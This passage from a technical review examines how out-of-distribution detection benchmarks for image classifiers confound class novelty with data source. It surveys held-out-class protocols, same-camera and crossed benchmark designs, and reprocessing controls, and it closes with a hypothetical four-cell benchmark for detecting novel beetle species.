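Such reversals can occur without differences in data collection. Tajwar and colleagues show this with two sets of artificial points on a plane. In the first, the outliers lie far from both the training points and the boundary between the two known classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from its boundary, so MSP had an AUROC of 0%, while a detector based on the distance to the nearest training point had 100%. In the second, the outliers lie close to the boundary, with a few stray training points nearby, and MSP reached 100% while the distance detector reached only 32.5%. A change in ranking therefore doesn't by itself show that a detector was recognizing a source.

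De la Jara and colleagues varied the known classes instead, and mostly kept the same pool of outliers. They applied seven detectors to CLIP on 17 datasets. Four of the detectors appear below. NegLabel also compares each image with thousands of WordNet words that don't name a known class. The figures are FPR95 values, here the share of OOD images that a detector accepts as known, so lower is better.

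| Known classes | Max-Logit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 2% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 24% | 32% | 0% | 70% |

Each of the seven detectors missed more than 80% of the outliers on at least one dataset. De la Jara and colleagues attribute many of the reversals to the level and sharpness of CLIP's similarity values. Level is how well an image matches its best class name, and sharpness is how far that match exceeds the average. MCM depends only on sharpness, because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the softmax unchanged. Satellite images match none of their class names sharply, so MCM does badly on them. On the bird species, level alone separates ID from OOD almost perfectly,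 which favours Max-Logit.

The number of known classes also matters. Max-Logit fell further behind MCM as the subset of ImageNet classes grew, even though the outliers stayed the same. The best of five detectors also changed across three models trained on images and text for 7 of 13 known-class datasets or groups of datasets.

This audit varies the known classes and the model more than the outliers, so it provides little evidence on whether a gain on one outlier dataset carries over to another. It is also confounded, because the outliers for EuroSAT are everyday photographs. The Mahalanobis detector could have achieved its perfect result there by telling satellite images from photographs, without any knowledge of the land-use classes. The detector's perfect result on quick line drawings could have the same explanation.

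De la Jara and colleagues also checked Huang and Li's four outlier sets. They found a photograph in Places, filed under "igloo", that is also in ImageNet's validation set. Both copies measure 600 × 480 pixels and are aligned, and 72.9% of their colour values are identical. The rest differ only because the files were encoded differently. The benchmark counts one copy as ID and the other as OOD, so a detector can classify both correctly only by detecting the difference in encoding.

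They do not estimate how common such duplicates are. They also compared CLIP features and found that the overlap in appearance goes well beyond this one picture. They measured how similar each image was to its nearest neighbour among 25,000 ImageNet images, and set a threshold that 95% of other ImageNet images passed. In each of the four outlier sets, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images also passed.

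## Which benchmark designs separate novelty from data collection?

Testing a detector on an outlier dataset that it wasn't fitted on shows whether it learned to recognize particular datasets, but the novel images still come from a different source than the known ones. To separate novelty from source, researchers need images for at least one of the two cells that a cross-dataset benchmark leaves empty: novel classes from the training source (novel/A) or known classes from another source (known/B).

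### Holding classes out of one dataset

The cheapest way to fill novel/A is to leave some classes of a labelled dataset out of training. Ahmed and Courville recommend this as the default test for object recognition, using CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. For a dataset with $k$ classes, the protocol is:

1. Remove one class from the training images.
2. Train a classifier on the remaining $k-1$ classes.
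3. Score all the test images, count the removed class as OOD, and compute the AP or AUROC.
4. Repeat until every class has been the novel one, then average the results.

Ahmed and Courville advise against using a single fixed split, because its choice of classes might favour some methods. They also advise against treating one class as known and many as novel, because in practice people who model a single class are usually looking for subtle variations of one object, such as a defect.

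The proposed harder tests use five groups of similar ImageNet classes: 12 hounds, 10 cars, 9 snakes, 6 spiders and 6 fungi. These tests are small. Each round with the spiders has 50 novel images and 250 known ones, so an AUROC of 75% would have a standard error of about four points. Averaging over rounds also reduces this error.

The protocol removes the difference in source, but it requires $k$ training runs, and researchers can't use a classifier already trained on all the classes. It also includes no images from a second source, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms a new camera would cause. Classes within the same dataset can still differ in how their data was collected. In ImageNet, for example, class is slightly correlated with JPEG settings.

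The Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze, Han and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a measure of difficulty. As Wang and colleagues describe it, one version splits the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset into known and unseen species, then sorts the unseen ones into easy and hard by how similar their visual attributes are to those of the known species. MSP had an AUROC of 88.1% on the easy species and 79.4% on the hard ones. All the birds come from CUB, so a change of dataset can't explain the difference.

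The ImageNet version of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) keeps all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as known and takes the unseen classes from ImageNet-21K. Researchers can therefore test existing ImageNet-1K classifiers, but they get only one fixed split. OpenOOD includes the hard part of this version as SSB-hard.

### A fault that cross-dataset benchmarks avoid

The first step of the held-out protocol is easy to get wrong. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the OOD class. The AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance. Both the model's training data and the data used to fit the detector contained memos, so the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

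Balachandran proposes a check for this leak that needs no retraining. It trains a linear classifier with labels to separate the supposed OOD class from the ID data. If this classifier reaches an AUROC of at least 95% but no ordinary detector reaches 65%, the class may have leaked into training. The reasoning is that a network separates its training classes well, so a leaked class is easy to pick out with labels but looks like the rest of the ID data without them.

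The check caught 18 of 20 leaks that Balachandran created on purpose and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. On the original memos, it caught the leak in only two of five runs when applied to the network's ordinary features. Balachandran also applied it to 24 standard cross-dataset pairs, such as CIFAR-10 with SVHN. It flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, and he attributes that flag to the difficulty of the pair.

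Anyone who holds classes out of a dataset has to check that none were left in the training set by accident. Cross-dataset benchmarks are unlikely to have this fault because their novel classes come from another dataset. Passing the check does not show whether a detector relies on the data's source. The work is also a preprint by a single author.

### Novel classes from the parent collection

ImageNet-OOD, like the ImageNet version of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, takes its novel classes from the larger collection that contains the training classes. This avoids retraining but creates two other problems.

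One problem is contamination. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) trace it to overlapping classes, such as "hayfield" and "hay", and to known objects that happen to be in the picture, such as an airplane in the sky.

The other problem is that many modern networks are pretrained on ImageNet-21K before they learn the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Krumpl and colleagues warn that these networks may already have seen images similar to the test images, which could inflate their scores. A fair test would use only networks trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K, which would exclude many of the strongest ones.

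Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein built NINCO in 2023 to deal with contamination. According to Balachandran, they had found objects from known classes in more than half the images of some widely used outlier sets. NINCO's 64 classes contain only hand-checked images, so its labels are much more reliable. But its novel images didn't come from ImageNet's pipeline. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* points out that specially made outlier sets may accidentally introduce covariate shift.

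NINCO still compares known classes from one source with novel classes from another. A detector that leads on both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD is more convincing than one that leads on only one of them, because its lead is less likely to come from a change of source or from overlap with pretraining data.

### One camera for every class

Krumpl and colleagues went further and recorded known and novel classes with the same machine. Their dataset, ICONIC-444, contains 3.1 million pictures of small objects in 444 classes, from almonds and wheat grains to glass shards and cigarette butts. A vibrating conveyor feeds the objects onto a chute, and a camera photographs them in free fall against a blue backlight. Each pixel covers 56 micrometres, and every picture shows a different object.

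The dataset has 387 food classes in 12 groups and 57 non-food classes in 7 groups. The four benchmark tasks use 7 almond products, 12 kinds of wheat, 29 seeds and kernels, or 324 undamaged foods as the known classes. The remaining food classes serve as near-OOD and 51 of the non-food classes as far-OOD. Both sets belong in novel/A. Krumpl and colleagues also include "extreme" outliers from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures, which belong in novel/B.

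They tested 22 detectors, a selection of which appears below. GRAM compares the correlations between a network's features with those found in training, and ATS adjusts the softmax for each image using activations from intermediate layers. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the four tasks, two kinds of network and three training runs.

| Detector | Other foods (novel/A) | Non-food objects (novel/A) | Other datasets (novel/B) |
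|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| ViM | 85.5% | 93.6% | 97.1% |
| MSP | 79.9% | 85.9% | 81.0% |
| Energy | 77.6% | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| ATS | 76.4% | 86.0% | 99.8% |

ATS beats MSP by 19 points on images from other datasets but trails it by 3.5 points on other foods. Someone who tested only on other datasets would think ATS was almost as good as GRAM. GRAM leads in all three columns, so some advantages carry over. But at a threshold that accepts 99% of known images, GRAM also accepts 54.6% of the other foods.

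Energy detects unfamiliar foods better than it detects images from other datasets, so outliers from an unrelated source aren't always easier to detect. The unfamiliar foods and the other datasets also differ in content, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the source. Isolating it would require pictures of the known foods taken by another machine, which ICONIC-444 doesn't have.

Using one machine doesn't guarantee identical data collection either. The team recorded one class at a time, so a change in lighting between sessions could look like a difference between classes. They compared a white reference target with saved values to catch such changes. They also covered the objects in the almond pictures with uniform blue and trained a classifier on the remaining background. Its accuracy was 18.8% on all three versions of the test set, as one would expect if it always named the same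 class. The background therefore seems to contain no information about the class. But this control can't detect a change in focus or colour that affects the object itself.

Resizing is a weaker point. The stored pictures measure between 256 × 256 and 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, depending on how large the objects in a class can be. Krumpl and colleagues resize them all to 256 × 256 and then crop them to 224 × 224. The resizing leaves pictures of the smallest objects unchanged but shrinks those of the largest to a quarter of their width. This could create artifacts that vary with class, even though the camera is the same. Keeping every class at the same scale would prevent this.

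The machine's settings suit food, so glass and other non-food objects may come out overexposed. Krumpl and colleagues accept this because the same thing would happen in a real sorting plant.

The design takes a lot of work and suits only some subjects. Every class had to consist of objects that were available in bulk and measured a few millimetres to centimetres. The results may also be specific to such uniform pictures. Krumpl and colleagues found that feature-based detectors did better on these pictures than detectors that modify activations, but that the ranking was different on ImageNet.

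### Crossed benchmarks

A crossed benchmark includes known classes from a new source, so researchers can measure directly how a detector reacts to the source. Only some of the benchmarks that test both kinds of shift fill all four cells. Known/A is present in each of these:

| Benchmark | Novel/A | Known/B | Novel/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet test by Hsu and colleagues | Photographs of unseen classes | Sketches of known classes | Sketches of unseen classes |
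| Full-spectrum DIGITS | None | House numbers, other handwritten digits | Letters, clothing, textures, photographs |
| Wang and colleagues | Unseen classes from ImageNet-21K | Corrupted images and artistic renditions | None |
| IS-OOD | ImageNet-21K images in a familiar style | Not a separate group | ImageNet-21K images in a less familiar style |
| ImageNet-FS-X | Half of the ImageNet classes | Other versions of the known half | Other versions of the novel half |

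On DomainNet, Hsu and colleagues found that their detector beat MSP on sketches of known classes but did worse than MSP on photographs of unseen classes. They compared every group with photographs of known classes, so they did not test how well a detector finds unseen classes among the sketches.

Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, tested this with a different split of DomainNet. They fitted detectors to known classes in four kinds of picture, then tested them on known and unseen classes in two new kinds, sketches and quick drawings. Five detectors using features from small ImageNet-type networks had AUROCs between 50.4% and 52.5%, close to chance. A nearest-neighbour detector did better with features from BLIP-2, a network trained on images and text, but reached only 65.1%.

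Smeu and colleagues also made a dataset by pasting cut-out objects onto landscapes. The same detector with BLIP-2 features had an AUROC of 96.7% on this dataset, even though the test images used kinds of landscape that were absent from training. A crossed test can therefore be nearly impossible or quite easy, depending on what changes along with the source.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced three benchmarks that count known classes with a new appearance as ID. In DIGITS, a classifier trains on MNIST's handwritten digits, and SVHN's house numbers are known/B. The energy score failed to separate known from novel images in this test. In COVID, the known classes are chest X-rays with and without the disease, and known/B consists of 375 X-rays from two other hospitals. All 375 show the disease, so the benchmark doesn't test how a detector handles X-rays of healthy patients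 from another hospital.

Known/B and novel/B also come from different sources in these benchmarks. In DIGITS, for example, house numbers are known and pictures of clothing are novel, but they also differ in many other ways. A detector could still improve its score by learning which sources contain novel classes.

The same paper proposes SEM, a detector that subtracts a score for image style from a score for all of an image's features, which is meant to cancel out appearance. Wang and colleagues tested SEM with a CIFAR-10 classifier on six outlier datasets, where it averaged 73.7%. On three tests with held-out classes, it scored only 40.2% to 43.9%. A detector designed to ignore style may therefore still fail to recognize new classes when the images come from the same source.

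Wang and colleagues tested the two kinds of shift separately. In their main result, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of Max-Logit from 94.4% to 98.6% on the six outlier datasets for CIFAR-10. On the easy unseen birds from CUB, it lowered the AUROC from 88.3% to 79.2% with Places as the extra outliers and to 75.2% with Flickr photographs. On the easy ImageNet classes, it raised the AUROC slightly with Places, from 80.3% to 82.4%. They found that outlier exposure works best when the extra outliers resemble those in the test, which is hard to arrange for larger benchmarks.

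Their design lacks novel/B, so it can't show whether a detector still finds new classes after the source changes. They also score detectors on how well they flag known classes whose appearance has changed, and treat higher scores as better. A detector meant to find only new classes shouldn't flag these, so for that purpose a high score is a fault.

### Grading both kinds of shift

Long and colleagues replaced the two-way division into sources with a scale. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, uses CLIP to estimate how far each ImageNet-21K image lies from ImageNet-1K in content and in appearance. They wrote short texts that combined many subjects with many styles, and trained a matrix to split CLIP's features into one half that changes with the subject and another that changes with the style. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so the matrix also works on images. For a test image $x$, the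 two distances are

$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x'} d(x_{\text{sem}}, x'_{\text{sem}}), \qquad D_{\text{cov}}(x) = \min_{x'} d(x_{\text{cov}}, x'_{\text{cov}})$$

where $x'$ runs over the ImageNet-1K images and $d$ is the cosine distance. In practice they use the tenth-nearest image to reduce noise. They divide each distance into eight levels, giving a grid of 64 cells.

The grid shows that the two shifts are hard to separate even within one parent collection. Of 11.6 million images, only 898 combine the highest level of semantic shift with the lowest level of covariate shift, and none combine the lowest level of semantic shift with the highest level of covariate shift. By comparison, 38,703 images are at the highest level of both.

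Most detectors gained nearly 40 points of AUROC from the lowest to the highest level of semantic shift. MSP's AUROC rose by 5.6 points per semantic level and fell by about 2 points per covariate level, so within this collection an unusual appearance made novel images slightly harder to detect. GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient, gained only 1.3 points per semantic level, and RankFeat, which removes the strongest component from the features, gained only 0.8.

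These results depend on CLIP's ability to separate content from style, which is imperfect. When Long and colleagues tried to name an image's class from the style half alone, they were right only 7.3% of the time, but guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. CLIP may also miss faint traces of processing that the detectors can use.

### The same class split in every source

ImageNet-FS-X, from the vision-language benchmark paper, has the cleanest crossed design of the five. It divides ImageNet-1K into 500 known and 500 novel classes, placing close relatives such as the dalmatian and the Great Pyrenees in different groups, and divides ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C the same way. Each source then supplies similar numbers of known and novel images, so a detector that only recognized the source would have an AUROC of about 50%.

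All nine CLIP-based detectors did worse on ImageNet-FS-X than on ImageNet-X, which uses only the original images. Their scores fell by 3.7 to 7.3 points, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90).

The nine detectors' ranking by AUROC on the usual outlier sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O combined) has a rank correlation of only 0.22 with their ranking on ImageNet-X. NegLabel drops from first place on the usual sets to eighth on ImageNet-X. The correlation is 0.63 for SSB-hard and NINCO combined, which consist mostly of images from ImageNet's parent collection. Nine detectors are too few for precise estimates, and the usual outliers are also less similar to the known classes. Still, in this comparison, a lead on the usual sets is a poor guide to which detector best separates closely related classes from the same source.

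The published AUROC for ImageNet-FS-X combines all the sources. If the four cells are equally large, it is the average of the AUROCs from the four comparisons between a novel and a known group. That average is 76% for the invented Detector 1, which reacts mostly to novelty, and 56% for Detector 2, which reacts mostly to the source. The combined score ranks the detectors correctly, but it doesn't show that Detector 2 fails because it flags known classes from the new source.

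Crossed benchmarks take more work to build because they require labeling the same classes in two sources. Researchers therefore tend to use sketches or digital corruptions, which change images much more than a new camera would. The same paper includes a more realistic test with wildlife-camera photographs, where known and novel animals appear at familiar and new camera locations. The nine detectors scored between 57.6% and 78.7%. The novel group also includes photographs without any animal, so the test partly measures something other than recognition of new species.

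Pretraining is a problem again with CLIP, because its training data probably included many of the supposedly novel classes. These tests measure whether CLIP can separate two lists of classes, which is somewhat different from detecting a class that was absent from its training data.

### Can reprocessing remove the difference?

Running an existing pair of datasets through the same resizing and compression removes differences that arise in those steps, such as the faulty resizing of LSUN, but it doesn't undo earlier processing.

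Two datasets still differ in noise if researchers have interpolated one more often than the other, as with brain scans aligned to the same atlas. To make them equal, researchers would have to apply the missing steps to the less interpolated one alone, which they can do only if they know how both were processed. If the raw files still exist, it is better to rerun every step from them.

One can also reduce all images to the quality of the worst ones, though this can leave traces of the source dataset. Saleknia and Sabokrou's networks still identified the correct web collection about 70% of the time after every photograph was shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels. Stronger degradation may hide more of these traces, but it also removes detail needed to tell similar classes apart. The classifier has to train on images processed the same way, or even test images from known classes will differ from its training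 data.

Reprocessing also can't change which images each dataset contains. If one dataset contains products on white backgrounds and the other holiday photographs, saving them all as the same kind of JPEG leaves the backgrounds as they were. Both empty cells also stay empty, so reprocessing can reduce the confound but can't show how much of it remains.

### Controls for an existing benchmark

Researchers who have to use a cross-dataset benchmark can add several controls.

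A source classifier is a network trained to tell the two datasets apart. If it can't, a detector probably can't exploit the source either. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because the network may be recognizing the novel classes. Training it on classes that occur in both datasets, or on small patches with little content, works better. Even then, high accuracy shows only that a detector could use the difference in source, and it may not.

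A benchmark can include a pixel baseline, which is a simple score such as Ahmed and Courville's colour mixture or the smoothness score of Tack and colleagues. If the baseline does about as well as the detector, passing the test doesn't require any knowledge of classes. Using more than one baseline helps, because the colour mixture did badly on the cropped LSUN scenes while a simple edge score did well.

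One control is to apply the same detector to the same kind of network with random weights. An AUROC well above or below 50% means that the two sets differ in ways the detector can pick up without learned classes. Training can change or reverse this effect, so subtracting the untrained network's AUROC from the trained network's would be a mistake.

**Known classes from the new source.** This control is the most informative of the four because it measures how the detector itself reacts to the new source. Sometimes the images already exist. For example, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses 10,000 ImageNet pictures of CIFAR-10's ten classes in its OBJECTS benchmark. A researcher testing a CIFAR-10 classifier on TinyImageNet could add these pictures as an approximate known/B set.

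The audit by Balachandran provides an unintended example of this last control. It treats STL-10 as OOD for CIFAR-10 classifiers, although nine of STL-10's ten classes are also in CIFAR-10. The better of two distance-based detectors reached an AUROC of 77% with one network and 80% with another. STL-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so these figures are averages of the AUROCs for the ten classes. Even if the one new class, monkeys, had an AUROC of 100%, the nine shared classes would have to average about 74% and 78%. The detectors were therefore mostly responding to differences between pictures of the same classes.

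### A benchmark for new beetle species

Suppose a team wants to detect beetle species absent from its classifier's training data. The team can photograph beetles on its own rig (A), and a museum (B) has pinned specimens of the same species and its own camera. The following hypothetical design uses one set of species to fill all four cells, with known and novel species each photographed at both A and B.

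The team chooses 40 species and photographs 100 beetles of each on rig A. The museum photographs 30 of each. Every photograph shows a different beetle. Both places photograph the beetles in random order, so that no species has its own session, and use the same scale for every species. The team processes all the raw files with the same software.

They divide the species into five groups of eight. In each of five rounds, one group is novel and the other 32 species are known. A new classifier trains on 60 beetles of each known species, all from rig A. Another 10 of each set the threshold so that 95% of known beetles pass. Of each novel species' 100 rig photographs, 30 go into the test and the other 70 stay unused in that round. The test also contains the remaining 30 rig photographs of each known species and all the museum photographs:

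| | Rig A | Museum B |
|---|---|---|
| Known species (32) | 960 photographs | 960 photographs |
| Novel species (8) | 240 photographs | 240 photographs |

The team trains the classifier and tunes the detector without using museum photographs or novel species. If a detector needs example outliers for tuning, the team photographs a few extra species on rig A and keeps them out of the test. The classifier also shouldn't start from a network pretrained on beetles.

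Each species is novel in exactly one round. If the AUROC for individual novel species had a standard deviation of 12 points, the average over eight species would have a standard error of about 4 points, compared with about 2 points for all 40. This calculation treats the species as independent, which is only roughly true. More photographs of the same eight species would barely reduce the standard error, so the rounds are worth the extra training.

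If $m$ stands for the average detector score in a cell, the team can calculate three effects:

$$s = m_{\text{novel/A}} - m_{\text{known/A}}, \qquad n = m_{\text{known/B}} - m_{\text{known/A}}$$

$$i = (m_{\text{novel/B}} - m_{\text{known/B}}) - (m_{\text{novel/A}} - m_{\text{known/A}})$$

Here $s$ is the effect of novelty on rig A, $n$ is the effect of the museum on known species, and $i$ is the interaction, or how much the effect of novelty changes from rig A to the museum. A cross-dataset benchmark would measure only the sum, $s + n + i$.

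Imagine a detector with average scores of 0 for known/A, 1.0 for novel/A, 0.8 for known/B and 1.2 for novel/B, and a standard deviation of 1 in each cell. Then $s = 1.0$, $n = 0.8$ and $i = -0.6$. The team should report all five of these comparisons:

| Comparison | AUROC | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Novel/A above known/A | 76% | Finding new species on the familiar rig |
| Known/B above known/A | 71% | Reacting to the museum |
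| Novel/B above known/B | 61% | Finding new species among museum photographs |
| Novel/A above known/B | 56% | Ranking a new species on the rig above a known one in the museum |
| Novel/B above known/A | 80% | What a cross-dataset benchmark would report |

The detector is much worse at finding new species within the museum's photographs, despite the respectable 80%. It also flags 20% of the museum's known beetles, compared with 5% on rig A. The team should report these shares as well, because the AUROC for known/B can be near 50% even when the scores are more widely spread.

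Other detectors may produce different patterns. The columns of the next table show AUROCs for the first three comparisons, and "high" means clearly above 50%.

| New species, rig A | Reaction to museum | New species, museum B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | About 50% | High | The detector finds new species in both places. If false alarms are also low, one threshold may suit both. |
| High | High | High | It finds new species but also reacts to the museum, which needs its own threshold. |
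| High | Below 50% | High | Museum photographs look too familiar, so new species there may pass the rig's threshold. |
| High | Any value | About 50% | It finds new species only on the familiar rig. |
| About 50% | High | About 50% | It mainly recognizes the museum. A cross-dataset test would make it look good. |
| About 50% | About 50% | About 50% | It finds neither new species nor the change of source. |

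These interpretations apply when the team wants to find new species. If the team wants to catch the classifier's mistakes instead, it should split the known beetles by whether the classifier named them correctly.

With this design, the team still can't tell what about the museum raises the scores. Its camera is different, but its beetles may also be older, faded and differently mounted. To separate these causes, the team could borrow five museum beetles of each species, 200 in all, and photograph them on rig A too. If the known species' scores fall to the usual level for rig A, the museum's photographic set-up raised them. If the scores stay as high as before, the specimens are the more likely cause.
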